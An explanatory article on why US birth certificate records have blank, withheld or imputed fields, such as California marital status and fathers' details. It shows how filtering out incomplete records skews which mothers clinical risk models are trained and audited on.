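# Missing Fields in Birth Records and the Fairness of Clinical Prediction Models

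## Birth records, "not stated" fields and complete-case filtering

Researchers who predict birth outcomes from US birth certificates often train their model only on records that have a value in every field the model uses. Statisticians call this complete-case filtering. It is convenient because many standard methods cannot handle missing values, and millions of births a year leave plenty of data. But the deleted births are not a random sample. Some of the women went home before anyone noticed a blank on a form, some were unmarried and had no father's details recorded, and some live in states that did not collect one of the fields. A model trained without these women may work less well for them, and testing it on the same filtered records would not reveal the problem.

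### How a birth becomes a record

Every state uses a version of the 2003 revision of the birth certificate, which the last states had adopted by the start of 2016. Its contents come from two worksheets, one of which the mother fills in herself. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the national template for that worksheet. *Mother's Worksheet for Child's Birth Certificate* (2016) covers topics including her schooling, race, Hispanic origin, marriage, height, weight before pregnancy and smoking. It has no box for declining to answer, so a mother who would rather not give her race leaves the question blank.

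Hospital staff fill in the facility worksheet from medical records. It covers the date of the first prenatal visit, risk factors such as diabetes or an earlier cesarean, and the method of delivery. CDC's *Guide to Completing the Facility Worksheets for the Certificate of Live Birth* lists the best source for each item. For prenatal care, that source is the prenatal record, which may be kept at a clinic outside the hospital.

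Under CDC's *Birth Edit Specifications for the 2003 Revision of the U.S. Standard Certificate* (2021), staff who find the education question blank should ask the mother, or enter "Unknown" if she has left the building.

The hospital sends the record to one of 57 registration offices. There is one for each state, the District of Columbia, New York City and five territories. The offices pass their files to the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), the part of the CDC that compiles vital statistics. NCHS checks the records for gaps, invalid codes and contradictions, asks the offices about problems, makes some edits itself, and publishes the result each year as the natality file.

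The natality file is an unusually good source of data for training models. According to NCHS's *User Guide to the 2024 Natality Public Use File*, the 2024 file includes 3,638,436 births in the 50 states and the District of Columbia, and the registration system captures more than 99% of all U.S. births. CDC's *U.S. Births down 1% in 2025* (2026) gives a provisional count of 3,606,400 for 2025. Anyone can download the files, back to 1968, for free. Hospital datasets rarely have such broad coverage. MIMIC-III, one of the most widely used, covers intensive-care patients at a single Boston hospital whose patients are largely white (Chen, Pierson and colleagues, *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care*, 2021).

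A typical model scores a pregnant woman's risk of preterm birth (before 37 completed weeks) or low birth weight (under 2,500 grams), so that a clinic can offer extra visits or a referral to the women with the highest scores. Another kind estimates the chance that a woman with an earlier cesarean will have a vaginal birth (VBAC) if she tries labor (a trial of labor, or TOLAC), which she and her doctor can consider when they choose how to deliver. Birth certificates also pose a problem unrelated to missing data, because staff complete them after the birth, while the clinic needs its prediction before. For example, the file includes total weight gain and the total number of prenatal visits, but nobody knows these at week 20.

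### Four kinds of absence

The simplest kind of gap is a "not stated" item, where the state collects the item but the record has no answer. The file marks the gap with a code, usually 9, 99 or U, so a father's age of 99 means that his age is missing. For a checkbox item such as risk factors, "not stated" means that staff ticked nothing, not even "None of the above". NCHS also changes some recorded answers to "not stated". It does this to any pre-pregnancy weight outside the range of 50 to 400 pounds, and to a mother's education when it is implausible for her age, such as a doctorate at 20.

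When a state or territory is a *non-reporting area* for an item, that item is missing from all of its records. The file leaves the field blank and sets a separate reporting flag to 0. California, for instance, does not report whether the infant was breastfeeding at discharge. A state can also be flagged as non-reporting for a question it did ask. In 2024, system errors in Georgia and North Carolina garbled the answers on infertility treatment, which may have been accurate when the women gave them, and NCHS flagged both states as non-reporting for those items.

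Some values are missing because a state withholds them by law. Since 2017, state law has kept NCHS from releasing the marital status of individual mothers for births in California or to its residents. California collects this information and supplies totals for the national tables, but the record-level file omits it. The legal cause is hard to spot from the labels. CDC's *Births Data Summary*, the documentation for the agency's online query tool, lists California's marital status as "Not Available" and its paternity acknowledgments as "Not Reported", though both are missing because of state law. California accounts for about one US birth in nine, and a researcher who keeps only records with marital status loses all of them.

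The last kind of missing value is *imputed*, meaning that NCHS has already filled the gap with an estimate, so the record looks complete. If a record lacks the mother's race, NCHS assigns her the father's. If that is missing too, it copies the mother's race from the nearest preceding record where it is known. NCHS imputed race in this way for 8.4% of births in 2024. Where a state asks about marriage directly and the answer is missing, NCHS codes the mother as married if the father's age is known and unmarried if it is not. A complete-case filter keeps all these records. Some women who would otherwise be dropped therefore stay in the data, but any comparison of a model's accuracy by race relies partly on imputed values unless the researcher uses the flag that marks them.

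The flag is blank when NCHS did *not* impute the mother's race. If someone left the flag in the dataset and dropped every row with a blank in any column, they would keep only the births for which NCHS had imputed the mother's race.

### What the filter deletes

Complete-case filtering means deleting every record that lacks a value in any field the model uses. Five invented births show how this adds up.

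| Birth | Mother's education | Month prenatal care began | Weight before pregnancy (lb) | Father's age | Low birth weight | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bachelor's degree | 2 | 140 | 34 | No | Yes |
| 2 | High school | not stated | 165 | 27 | No | No |
| 3 | Some college | 3 | not stated | 30 | No | No |
| 4 | High school | 5 | 150 | not stated | Yes | No |
| 5 | not stated | 3 | 128 | 41 | No | No |

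Each field is missing from one birth in five, but the filter deletes four births in five, including the only one with the outcome. If the researcher left the father's age out of the model, the filter would keep birth 4, so the choice of predictors also determines which women are included.

When a model uses many fields, complete-case filtering can delete a large share of records even if each field is rarely blank. Suppose there are twelve fields and each is missing from 2% of records. If all the blanks are on the same records, the filter deletes 2%. If no two blanks share a record, it deletes 24%. If the blanks fall independently, it deletes 1 − 0.98¹², or about 21.5%. Real birth records lie between the extremes because blanks cluster. A record without the father's age will usually lack his race and education too. When NCHS computes the percentage for a characteristic in its own tables, it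 avoids this loss by leaving out only the births for which that characteristic is unknown.

The *analytic sample* is the set of records that remain after all exclusions. The *target population* is the people for whom the predictions are meant, such as all pregnant women in the country. Chen and colleagues describe problems that can arise when the two differ. For example, a model of acute kidney injury trained on data from 703,782 adults performed worse for female patients, who made up 6.38% of the training data. Chen and colleagues focus mostly on losses that occur while hospitals and agencies collect data. Filtering causes further losses after collection, when researchers discard existing records.

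Let X stand for the predictors, Y for the outcome (1 if it occurred, 0 if not), and G for the group a woman belongs to, by race, income or place. R is 1 if the record has every required field and 0 otherwise. The *completeness probability*, P(R = 1 | X, Y, G), is the chance that a record with given values of X, Y and G is complete. The risk in the target population is P(Y = 1 | X), but a model trained only on complete records estimates P(Y = 1 | X, R = 1). Whether the two are equal depends on why the fields are missing.

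R = 1 means only that the fields are filled in, whether or not the entries are correct. An unticked box on an otherwise complete form is read as "No". Among women with a previous cesarean who delivered a single baby at term, the rate of uterine rupture was 0.32% in a study of 19 institutions from 1999 to 2002 and 0.08% on birth certificates in 2014. The periods differ, but NCHS takes the gap as a sign that certificates probably underreport such events.

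### Missingness mechanisms

Statisticians sort the reasons for missing data by what the chance of a gap depends on.

The probability that a record is complete may be the same for every record, which is usually called *missing completely at random*. An example would be an upload fault that wiped a field from one record in a thousand, regardless of who the mother was. Pure cases are hard to find in birth records. The system errors in Georgia and North Carolina come close because they were unrelated to the women's answers, but they did depend on where the women lived.

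The chance of a gap may instead depend only on facts that the file records, which statisticians confusingly call *missing at random*. The father's details are the clearest example. If the mother is unmarried and the parents have not signed a paternity acknowledgment, CDC's rules require his date of birth, race and education to be blank. Marital status and acknowledgment are both in the file for most states, so a researcher can see which women the rule affects. For a model that uses the father's age, these women's records have a completeness probability of zero by design, so the model has no complete records from them to learn from.

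The chance that a value is missing may also depend on facts that the file does not record, including the value itself, in which case the data are *missing not at random*. For example, the edit to pre-pregnancy weight changes a reported 410 pounds to "not stated" because the weight is so high, though some entries that extreme will be typing errors. Leaving the hospital early is a more likely cause in practice, and the file has no field for length of stay.

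The missingness mechanism assigned to a blank field can depend on which other data are available. In most states, a blank for the father's age can be traced to marital status and paternity acknowledgment, but California withholds both, so the reason for the gap is unrecorded there. A similar problem affects every state because the public file has omitted state and county of birth since the 2005 data year. Gaps that follow state lines may therefore look random to the people most likely to train a model on the file. Because R records only whether all fields are present, one filter can mix all of these mechanisms.

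### Measuring performance by group

Three measures are enough for most comparisons between groups. The *AUC* (area under the curve) for a group is the chance that the model ranks a random member with the outcome above a random member without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. *Calibration* is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If the model gives 1,000 women in a group a risk of 10%, about 100 of them should have the outcome. The *false negative rate* for group g is the share of women with the outcome who score below t, the threshold above which a clinic acts, or P(score < t | Y = 1, G = g).

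A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose it gives every woman in one group half her true risk. The order of the women within the group stays the same, so the group's AUC does not change, but its calibration is off by a factor of two. If the clinic acts at a predicted risk of 10%, every woman in the group whose true risk is between 10% and 20% falls below the threshold, and the false negative rate rises. Reporting only AUC by group would reveal neither problem. If a researcher filters before setting aside the test data, all of these measures describe only women with R = 1.

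When the model wrongly scores a woman as low risk, she misses the extra visits or the referral. If such errors fall mostly on one group, that group gets less care for the same need. In the United States, Black mothers already die in childbirth at three times the rate of white mothers, and Chen and colleagues warn that a biased model could produce automated risk scores that disadvantage them further.

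## Official counts: which fields are missing, and in which states

The number of women a complete-case filter removes depends on how often each field is blank, which NCHS reports in its guide to the natality file. A table in the 2024 guide gives the percentage of records on which each item was "not stated" for every state and territory, the District of Columbia and New York City. The national percentages cover the 3,628,934 births to US residents. The file also includes 9,502 births to women who live outside the 50 states and the District of Columbia, which researchers have to remove to reproduce the national percentages.

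### The fields most often blank

Birth weight and the estimated length of the pregnancy are each missing from only 0.1% of records, so a model of low birth weight or preterm birth loses women mainly because a predictor is blank. Because the outcomes of the deleted births are still in the file, a researcher can easily compare them with the outcomes of the births that stayed.

The largest gaps are in the father's details. His race is not stated on 18.4% of records (about 668,000 births), his education on 12.6%, his Hispanic origin on 11.5% and his age on 10.0%. NCHS attributes much of this to births to unmarried mothers, and adds that changes in delivery-room policy during the pandemic, from 2020 to 2023, may have left more fathers unrecorded. If so, excluding records that lack the father's details removes some women from those years who would have stayed in the data had they given birth in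 2019.

The interval since the mother's last pregnancy is blank on 10.6% of records, while the interval since her last live birth is blank on only 2.9%. Calculating the pregnancy interval also requires the date of any miscarriage, abortion or stillbirth, which hospitals often lack. In the District of Columbia, Hawaii, Maryland and New York, the month of that date is unknown on more than 15% of records. Women who have had only live births don't need this extra date, so dropping records with a blank pregnancy interval probably excludes a disproportionate number of women who have lost or ended a pregnancy. That history could well matter for a model of preterm birth.

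Fields about the current pregnancy are blank less often. Weight gain is blank on 3.0% of records, pre-pregnancy weight on 2.1%, and the mother's education, the month prenatal care began and the number of prenatal visits on 1.9% each. Source of payment is blank on 0.8% and smoking on 0.5%.

A field that is rarely marked "not stated" can still lack a usable value on most records. The 10-minute Apgar score, a rating of the newborn's condition, is "not stated" on only 0.6% of records. But it is required only if the 5-minute score is below 6, which happens in about 1.3% of births, and for the rest the correct entry is "not applicable". The interval since the last live birth is also "not applicable" for mothers who have not had one. If a researcher's code treats "not applicable" as missing and drops those records, a model that uses this interval will exclude every first-time mother.

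### How much the states differ

The national figures average over very different states.

| Field | United States | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Father's race | 18.4% | Hawaii, 7.9% | Wisconsin, 37.1% |
| Father's education | 12.6% | New Hampshire, 5.7% | Wisconsin, 36.7% |
| Father's age | 10.0% | New Hampshire, 4.1% | Wisconsin, 32.9% |
| Pregnancy interval | 10.6% | Montana, 1.4% | District of Columbia, 21.4% |
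| Weight gain | 3.0% | Montana, 0.4% | Washington, 11.3% |
| Mother's education | 1.9% | Montana, 0.1% | California, 8.7% |
| Number of prenatal visits | 1.9% | Montana and New Jersey, 0.1% | Hawaii, 7.3% |

The table leaves out the territories, where some rates are even higher. In the US Virgin Islands, the number of prenatal visits is missing from 13.4% of records.

Excluding records without the father's education would cut Wisconsin's share of the national sample from 1.6% to 1.2%. Measures of overall accuracy would not show that change, but a clinic in Milwaukee would be using a model whose training data included fewer than two thirds of the state's births. Hawaii has the highest rate of missing prenatal visit data, but Washington, at 7.1%, has more than five times as many records without them because it is a larger state. California accounts for about half of all US records without the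 mother's education. In the rest of the country, about 1% of records lack it.

Marriage cannot explain all of the gaps in the father's details. In Vermont, his age is missing from 5.8% of birth records and his education from 32.1%, so at least a quarter of the records give his age but not his education. Oregon has a similar difference between the father's age (8.1% missing) and his race (26.8%). A researcher who includes the father's race in a model instead of his age can lose three times as many Oregon births.

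The guide does not show how often blanks fall in the same record, so its percentages give only a range for the share of births a filter deletes, from the highest single rate to the sum of the rates. For a model that needs the mother's education, pre-pregnancy weight and smoking, the month prenatal care began, and the source of payment, the filter deletes between 2.1% and 7.2% of births nationally, at most about 0.5% in Montana, and between 7.0% and 22.7% in Washington.

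### Items that whole states do not supply

The "not stated" percentages exclude states that do not report an item at all, so they can understate how many records a filter for incomplete data deletes. Breastfeeding at discharge is "not stated" on 0.9% of records from the District of Columbia and the 49 states that report it. California does not report it, and when its births are included, the value is missing for about 12% of US births.

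Source of payment has an even wider gap in its more detailed version. The basic version has four categories (private insurance, Medicaid, self-pay and other) and is blank on 0.8% of records. The detailed version splits "other" into groups such as the Indian Health Service and military insurance. Thirteen states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, do not supply it, and NCHS puts its coverage at 62.6% of births.

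Researchers can use the reporting flags to distinguish these gaps from unanswered questions. Most of the flags' names start with F_, as in F_MEDUC for the mother's education and F_MHISP for her Hispanic origin.

The distinction between the two can change, though. NCHS flagged American Samoa as non-reporting for the interval between births because more than 25% of its records lacked the date of the last live birth. It flagged Virginia for spina bifida because the state had reported no cases since 2014. Virginia's hospitals did fill in the form, so before NCHS set the flag, a model would have treated a decade of unticked boxes as evidence that no babies had spina bifida.

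### California and marital status

The largest loss in the natality file is the marital status of California mothers, which NCHS has had to withhold since 2017. The guide's table does not show this gap because it has no column for marital status. Under section 102426 of the California Health and Safety Code, registrars record the mother's marital status electronically and keep it off the paper certificate. The law forbids disclosure to anyone except two state departments and the federal government, which may have the information for statistical purposes if nothing in it identifies the mother. Publishing this information in a file that anyone can download would presumably break that rule.

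California residents had 402,075 births in 2024, 11.1% of the US total. A researcher who left out one field could keep most of these records.

*Fast Uncertainty Quantification for Kernel-Based Estimators in Large-Scale Causal Inference* (Kosko, Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a filter in unusual detail. The paper tests a faster way to compute confidence intervals, using the 2023 natality file to estimate how much smoking in pregnancy lowers birth weight. The analysis needed eight facts about each mother: age, education, race, Hispanic origin, marital status, number of previous births, month prenatal care began and source of payment.

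| Step | Births removed | Births left |
|---|---|---|
| All records in the 2023 file | – | 3,605,081 |
| Remove twins and other multiple births | 113,346 | 3,491,735 |
| Remove missing or implausible birth weights | 4,071 | 3,487,664 |
| Remove births lacking any of the eight facts | 506,925 | 2,980,739 |

The last step deleted 14.5% of the remaining 3,487,664 births. Marital status was missing for 389,278 of those 3,487,664, and it was the only one of the eight facts missing for 344,129. If the filter had not required marital status, it would have deleted 162,796 births, or 4.7%. Kosko and colleagues name marital status as the main cause of the loss, but they do not mention California in their description of the sample.

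The births with missing marital status must be almost entirely from California. When other states ask about marriage and get no answer, NCHS fills in a value, so the field is rarely blank outside California. The missing share, 11.2% of singleton births, is also consistent with this.

If the births without marital status are indeed California's, that state's records are also less complete in other ways. Of these births, 45,149 (11.6%) lacked at least one of the other seven facts, compared with 3.8% of births in the rest of the country. Dropping marital status from the model would therefore restore most of California's births, but they would still be excluded at about three times the rate in other states. The high rate of missing education data is probably the main reason.

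The same counts give a rare measure of how much blanks overlap. Apart from marital status, five of the facts had gaps: prenatal care (64,166 births), education (61,787), Hispanic origin (31,153), source of payment (24,952) and number of previous births (8,698). Removing every birth with a gap in any of these five would have deleted 162,796 births. It would have deleted 190,756 if no record had more than one gap, and about 187,000 if the gaps had been independent of one another. Blanks do cluster on the same records, but not by much, so for fields like these the sum of the separate rates is a fair first estimate of the total loss.

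The missing state probably matters little to Kosko and colleagues' conclusions, which concern the speed and reliability of a statistical method. It would matter more for a risk score meant for use in Los Angeles.

### Values that look complete

Kosko and colleagues found no births with the mother's race or age missing, because NCHS had already filled in the missing values. It imputed the mother's race for 8.1% of births in 2023 and 8.4% (about 306,000 births) in 2024.

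Errors in imputed race affect subgroup audits. Suppose a model misses 40% of low-birth-weight births among Black women and 20% among white women, and a tenth of the women recorded as Black who had these births are white. The audit would find a miss rate of 38% for the Black group. Such errors usually shrink the gap between groups, so an audit that includes imputed races is more likely to understate a disparity than to show one that doesn't exist.

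MRACEIMP flags these records. It is 1 if the mother's race was unknown and 2 if her answer was one that NCHS used to code as "all other races". The simplest precaution is to run the audit twice, with and without the flagged records. However, leaving them out removes the women who did not give a race.

The 8.4% for race is much higher than the 1.0% of mothers whose Hispanic origin is not stated, although both questions are on the same worksheet. One plausible explanation is that many Hispanic women answer the question about origin and then find no race on the list that fits. Tabulating MRACEIMP against Hispanic origin in the public file would test this. If the explanation is right, the imputed races do little harm to an audit that puts all Hispanic women in one group, as NCHS does in most of its own tables, and more harm to one that uses race alone.

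NCHS fills in three other items, though far less often:

- **Marital status.** The answer was missing on 0.1% of records in 2024 in the areas that ask the question directly. The flag is MAR_IMP. New York State outside New York City works differently: for some or all births there, NCHS infers that the mother is unmarried if the parents have signed a paternity acknowledgment or the father's name is missing. A model trained on both marital status and the father's details is partly using the same information twice for those women.
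- **Mother's age.** NCHS imputed it for 703 records, from the previous record with the same race and number of pregnancies. The flag is MAGE_IMPFLG.
- **Plurality**, meaning whether the birth was a single baby, a twin or more. NCHS treated all 1,694 records with no answer as single births. Twins tend to be small, so any twins among them would look like unexplained cases of low birth weight in a study of single births.

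Researchers also fill in missing values themselves. If a woman's smoking is unknown for one trimester and she reports none in the others, NCHS classifies her smoking as unknown. Kosko and colleagues instead counted unknown cigarettes as zero. As a result, 7,540 women with no smoking information for any trimester entered their sample as non-smokers, which they list as a limitation. Unlike complete-case filtering, this method keeps every woman, but it probably puts some smokers in the wrong group.

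Some recorded values are unreliable, and no filter removes the records that contain them. The number of prenatal visits is blank on only 0.7% of Virginia's records, but NCHS lists it among the state's items with documented underreporting or inaccurate reporting. NCHS also lists eclampsia (seizures caused by high blood pressure in pregnancy) for the District of Columbia, where more than a quarter of births took place in facilities that reported no cases.

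### A file without states

The public file doesn't identify states, so researchers can easily miss the loss of a whole state. The 11% of records with marital status blank are scattered through 3.6 million rows, and a researcher could naturally assume that some women everywhere declined to answer. A table of the sample by age, race and education would not reveal the problem unless the researcher already knew the demographics of California's births.

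There are two ways to recover the geographic detail. According to *Births*, the official report on the 2024 data (Osterman, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026), a file that includes it may be available on request. The other way is WONDER, the CDC's free online query tool, which can break down births by the mother's state of residence, by how urban her county is, and by the county itself if it has at least 100,000 people. WONDER returns only counts and hides any from 1 to 9, so it can't replace individual records for training a model. But it can show within minutes that the births with no marital status are in California. Its percentages can differ from the published ones because it includes unknown answers in the denominator unless the user removes them.

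Researchers can also identify births to California residents in the public file. In 2024, California was the only state that did not report the breastfeeding item, so a reporting flag of 0 for that item marks these births. Comparing the flag with the blanks in any other field shows what share of that field's missing values come from births to California residents.

Missing fields are harder to handle in studies of older births because states adopted the 2003 birth certificate one by one, so the files for 2003 to 2015 mix it with the older version. The new certificate changed some questions and added others, such as those on severe maternal complications. If a model of births in 2010 uses a question that exists only on the new certificate, a filter for complete records deletes every birth in the states that still used the old one, and the records no longer show which states those were. The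 current single-race categories also do not cover the whole country before 2016, so Osterman and colleagues begin their trends by race in that year.

Some states did not report whether a home birth was planned until 2021, or eclampsia until 2022. If a researcher pools data from 2016 to 2024 and keeps only records that report either item, the states in the sample change over time. A change in a model's accuracy could then be due to the change in states.

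### Race and income

The guide's table breaks down missing data by item and by state. It does not break it down by race or income, and the birth certificate does not record income. The closest substitutes for income are source of payment and whether the mother received food through WIC, the federal nutrition program for low-income women and young children. Both items are also blank on some records. WIC is blank on 1.2% of records nationally and 10.2% in Hawaii.

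Filtering out records without the father's details probably removes Black mothers more often than white or Asian mothers, because those details are missing mostly when the parents are unmarried. In 2024, according to Osterman and colleagues, 68.6% of births to Black mothers were to unmarried women, compared with 26.2% of births to white mothers and 11.5% of births to Asian mothers. However, marital status is only a rough guide to which records lack these details. Unmarried women accounted for 39.5% of all births, but the father's age is missing from only 10.0% of records. Most unmarried mothers evidently have a father on the certificate, and the share who do may differ between groups.

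Anyone can count this directly, because each record in the public file includes the mother's race and all of the father's fields. About one mother in twelve would be counted under an imputed race.

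## Observational studies: whose records are incomplete

NCHS's tables show how often each field is blank but do not link the blanks to what happened to mothers and babies. Gould, Chavez and colleagues (2002) examined that link in California in *Incomplete birth certificates*. They checked 538,945 certificates for 13 items that help predict poor outcomes and found that 7.25%, about 39,000, were incomplete. Blanks were most common for women at high risk and for babies who died within a day of birth. Infant death rates rose with the number of missing items, both in the first four weeks and over the rest of the first year. Gould and colleagues warned that "cleaning" the data removes the mothers and infants at highest risk, and advised researchers to keep incomplete records.

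The deaths on the first day complicate this finding, because a baby's death can cause the blanks. Staff may be treating the newborn when they would normally collect the mother's answers, and parents who have just lost a child may not want to answer questions about their schooling. A blank caused this way does not indicate a woman's risk at week 20, when a clinic would want its prediction. Blanks are harder to explain this way when the baby died after the first month, since staff usually finish the certificate within days of the birth, though some of those babies will have been in intensive care from the start.

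### Deaths among the deleted records

National data from 2014 to 2021 show a similar pattern. *Non-linear associations of maternal pre-pregnancy body mass index with risk of stillbirth* (Thornton, Cornish and Lawlor, 2023) analyzed only complete records, about 92% of the total, but also reported death rates for the full sample, so the rates among the excluded records can be calculated by subtraction.

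| Outcome | All records | Complete records | Deleted records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stillbirth at 24 weeks or later, per 1,000 births | 3.7 | 2.8 | about 14 |
| Death in the first 28 days, per 1,000 live births | 3.8 | 3.3 | about 9 |
| Death in the first year, per 1,000 live births | 5.6 | 5.1 | 11 to 12 |

The figures in the last column are approximate because the paper gives two different totals for live births. With either total, babies with deleted records died at more than twice the rate of the others.

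The filter deleted the records of 31% of stillbirths. Some of that loss may be due to paperwork, since stillbirths have their own certificates and NCHS publishes them in a separate file. Live births are a cleaner test, and among them the filter deleted the records of 18% of the babies who died in their first four weeks, 11% of those who died later in the first year, and 7% to 8% of all babies. If blanks came only from the disruption of an early death, the filter should have deleted records of later deaths at about the same rate as those of other births. If blanks came only from the mothers' circumstances, I'd expect the rates for early and later deaths to be more similar. Both causes probably contribute.

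Thornton and colleagues studied the shape of the relationship between weight and risk. Deleting incomplete records can leave that shape intact under conditions they thought plausible. A prediction model also has to get the level of risk right, and a model trained on these complete records to predict stillbirth would start from a rate about a quarter too low.

### Which mothers the filter removed

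Thornton and colleagues describe the two samples as similar in everything except the death rates. The make-up of the samples was similar, with Black mothers accounting for 16% of the full sample and 15% of the complete one. But by the same counts, the filter removed quite different shares of each group.

| Mothers in the live-birth data | Births deleted |
|---|---|
| White | 6.8% |
| Mixed race | 7.2% |
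| American Indian or Alaska Native | 8.3% |
| Black | 9.5% |
| Asian | 9.7% |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 16.6% |
| With a college degree | 5.2% |
| Without a high school diploma | 8.3% |
| Under 20 | 5.8% |
| 40 or older | 11.8% |
| No earlier births | 4.6% |
| Four or more earlier births | 11.8% |

A woman whose education is blank appears in neither education row, so those two figures count only the losses caused by other fields.

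The filter kept a larger share of teenagers than of women over 40, and the largest share of first-time mothers, so it did not simply remove disadvantaged women. One required fact was whether the mother had given birth in the previous 12 months, which a first-time mother cannot leave blank. Some of the racial differences may also be geographic, because a few states still used the old certificate in 2014 and 2015, and it had no field for the mother's height, which the study required.

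Missing data also vary with the mother's country of birth. Barreto, Formanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Preterm Birth Risk and Maternal Nativity, Ethnicity, and Race*, studied 34.5 million single births in US hospitals from 2009 to 2018. They deleted records that lacked the mother's race, ethnicity or country of birth, but kept those with blanks in other fields and categorized the blanks as "missing". Among the records they kept, education was missing for 1.2% of Black mothers born in the United States, 1.5% of white mothers born there, and 3.1% of Black mothers born abroad. It was missing for 10.2% of Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander mothers born in the United States and 17.9% of those born abroad.

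A filter on education alone would thus remove slightly fewer US-born Black mothers than US-born white mothers. The larger loss of Black mothers in Thornton and colleagues' data must come mostly from other fields or from the states where they lived. Grouping mothers only by race can also hide the group with the most blanks. An audit that treats all Black mothers as one group would mostly describe women born in the United States, who were 84% of the Black mothers in Barreto and colleagues' study.

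*Missing information in birth certificates in Brussels after reinforcement of data collection* (Minsart, Buekens and colleagues, 2012) reports a similar divide by mothers' nationality at birth. In 2009, education was missing for 3.8% of Belgian mothers, 8.1% of mothers from the Maghreb, 9.4% of those from Eastern Europe and 9.8% of those from sub-Saharan Africa. Medical items such as admission to intensive care had no such gap that year. Language is unlikely to explain the highest figure, since most of the sub-Saharan mothers came from countries where French is widely spoken. Minsart and colleagues suggest that schooling in a foreign system is hard to classify, and that women without legal residence may be wary of giving officials personal information.

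The Brussels study also shows that office practice can quickly change the number of blanks. In January 2008, 64% of incoming certificates had a gap or a suspected error. A new perinatal center then sent reminders to doctors and midwives, met the head midwives every month, and returned lists of errors to hospitals and city offices. By December the figure was 21%. Between 2008 and 2009, the share of final records that did not show whether the baby had needed help with breathing fell from 15.5% to 0.4%. The share without the mother's education fell only from 9.5% to 6.5%, probably because staff can look up a medical fact later but have to get her schooling from the parents. So if incomplete records are filtered out, a better-run registry may lose fewer women overall but still lose immigrants more often than others.

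### Preterm birth

Most models built on birth certificates predict outcomes more common than death. For preterm birth, the best evidence on whether fields can be blank before the outcome occurs is a conference abstract, *Data Missingness as a Risk Factor for Preterm Birth* (Wong, Bright and Wong, 2026). It used data from nuMoM2b, a US study that followed first-time mothers through pregnancy. The items chosen were ones a clinic could collect at an early prenatal visit, so early births are unlikely to have caused most of the blanks.

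Of the 8,955 women, 3,822 (43%) had records missing at least one item. Their odds of a preterm birth were 1.6 times those of women with complete records. The abstract gives no rates, but if 8% of women with complete records had a preterm birth, the rate among women with incomplete records would be about 12%.

Among women with complete records, obesity, smoking and poverty were associated with a higher risk of preterm birth, and college education and alcohol use with a lower one, though the alcohol association is presumably not causal. More troubling, none of the five associations was statistically significant among women with incomplete records. If the risk factors really do relate to preterm birth differently in the two groups, a model trained on complete records would weight them incorrectly for women with incomplete records, and correcting the overall rate would not fix this.

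The abstract doesn't establish that, though. An association can lose significance because the estimate is less precise, and each predictor must be blank for some of the women with incomplete records, which shrinks the sample for that predictor. The relevant test is whether the associations differ between the two groups, and the abstract doesn't report one. Sample size alone is not an obvious explanation, however, because at the rates in the example above, the incomplete group would include about 470 preterm births and the complete group about 410.

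A much larger California study excluded records for a different reason and found nearly the same difference in risk. In *The University of California Study of Outcomes in Mothers and Infants*, Baer, Bandoli and colleagues (2024) could link 90.6% of the certificates of 8.04 million live births from 2005 to 2020 to the hospital records of both mother and baby. They compared the preterm birth rate in all the certificates with the rate in the linked ones, and the rate in the unlinked ones can be calculated from their counts.

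| Mother's race or ethnicity | All births | Linked | Not linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All mothers | 8.9% | 8.5% | 13.0% |
| White, not Hispanic | 8.3% | 8.0% | 10.7% |
| Asian | 8.5% | 8.2% | 12.1% |
| Hispanic | 8.8% | 8.3% | 14.3% |
| Black | 12.7% | 12.3% | 16.2% |
| Unknown | 11.4% | 10.3% | 16.0% |

The odds of preterm birth were again about 1.6 times as high among the excluded births, although the match with nuMoM2b may be a coincidence. Excluding these births lowered the preterm birth rate in every group. The ratio between the Black and white rates stayed at about 1.5, but the small gap between Hispanic and white mothers shrank by a third, from 0.50 to 0.33 percentage points. A researcher who checked only the Black–white ratio would have concluded that the exclusion did not distort comparisons between groups.

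Blank fields contribute to failed links between birth certificates and hospital records. Baer and colleagues' program awards points for each item that agrees between the two records, and accepts a link to the mother's record only if the total reaches 40. An empty field earns no points. The program found both links for 84% of births with no education entry and 80% of those with no race, but for only 20% of the 1,788 births without the mother's age.

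The babies at greatest risk were the hardest to link. The program found both links for 73% of babies born before 28 weeks and for 91% of those born at term. This gap remained even though the scoring gives extra points when both records show a very early birth. Of the babies with no link to the mother's hospital record, 0.85% died within a year, compared with 0.44% of the rest.

The program linked 93% of births paid for by Medi-Cal, California's Medicaid program for people on low incomes, and 91% of those with private insurance. It linked only 78% of births to women who paid for themselves and 66% of those in a mixed category that includes military insurance and births without medical attendance. Mothers with less than 12 years of schooling were more likely to stay in the data than mothers with more than 12. Thornton and colleagues' sample showed the opposite pattern by education, so a researcher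 can't assume that a filter is always more likely to keep women with more money or schooling.

### Births with no father recorded

Direct counts confirm that dropping records without the father's details removes a larger share of Black mothers than of white mothers. In *Both parents matter*, a national study of air pollution and birth outcomes, the father's information was missing for 36% of Black mothers, 20% of American Indian and Alaska Native mothers, 8% of white mothers and 4% of Asian and Pacific Islander mothers. Adding one of the father's details to a model and dropping incomplete records could therefore exclude more than a third of its Black births.

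These women also have worse outcomes on average. In *Missing paternal demographics*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2004) compared 152,233 pairs of US twins born from 1995 to 1997 by whether their records included the father's age and race. They chose twins partly because bad outcomes are more common among them and so easier to compare.

| | Age and race present | One missing | Both missing |
|---|---|---|---|
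| Twin pairs | 129,651 | 3,018 | 19,564 |
| Mother is Black | 12.1% | 26.3% | 51.3% |
| Mother is unmarried | 17.4% | 61.0% | 95.9% |
| Mother has under 12 years of schooling | 13.1% | 28.4% | 36.1% |
| Preterm birth | 53.5% | 57.8% | 59.6% |
| Low birth weight | 51.4% | 60.0% | 64.6% |
| Stillbirth | 0.85% | 3.28% | 1.59% |
| Death in the first 28 days | 1.92% | 3.83% | 3.90% |

At these rates, a filter requiring the father's age and race would have deleted the records of about 41% of the Black mothers and 9% of the white mothers, close to the figures in *Both parents matter*.

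Tan and colleagues did not adjust the outcomes for the mothers' age, race or schooling, and they attribute most of the difference to such factors. They also expect smaller differences among single births. Diabetes, however, was less common among mothers with both details missing (2.2%) than among those with neither missing (3.5%), probably because the first group was younger.

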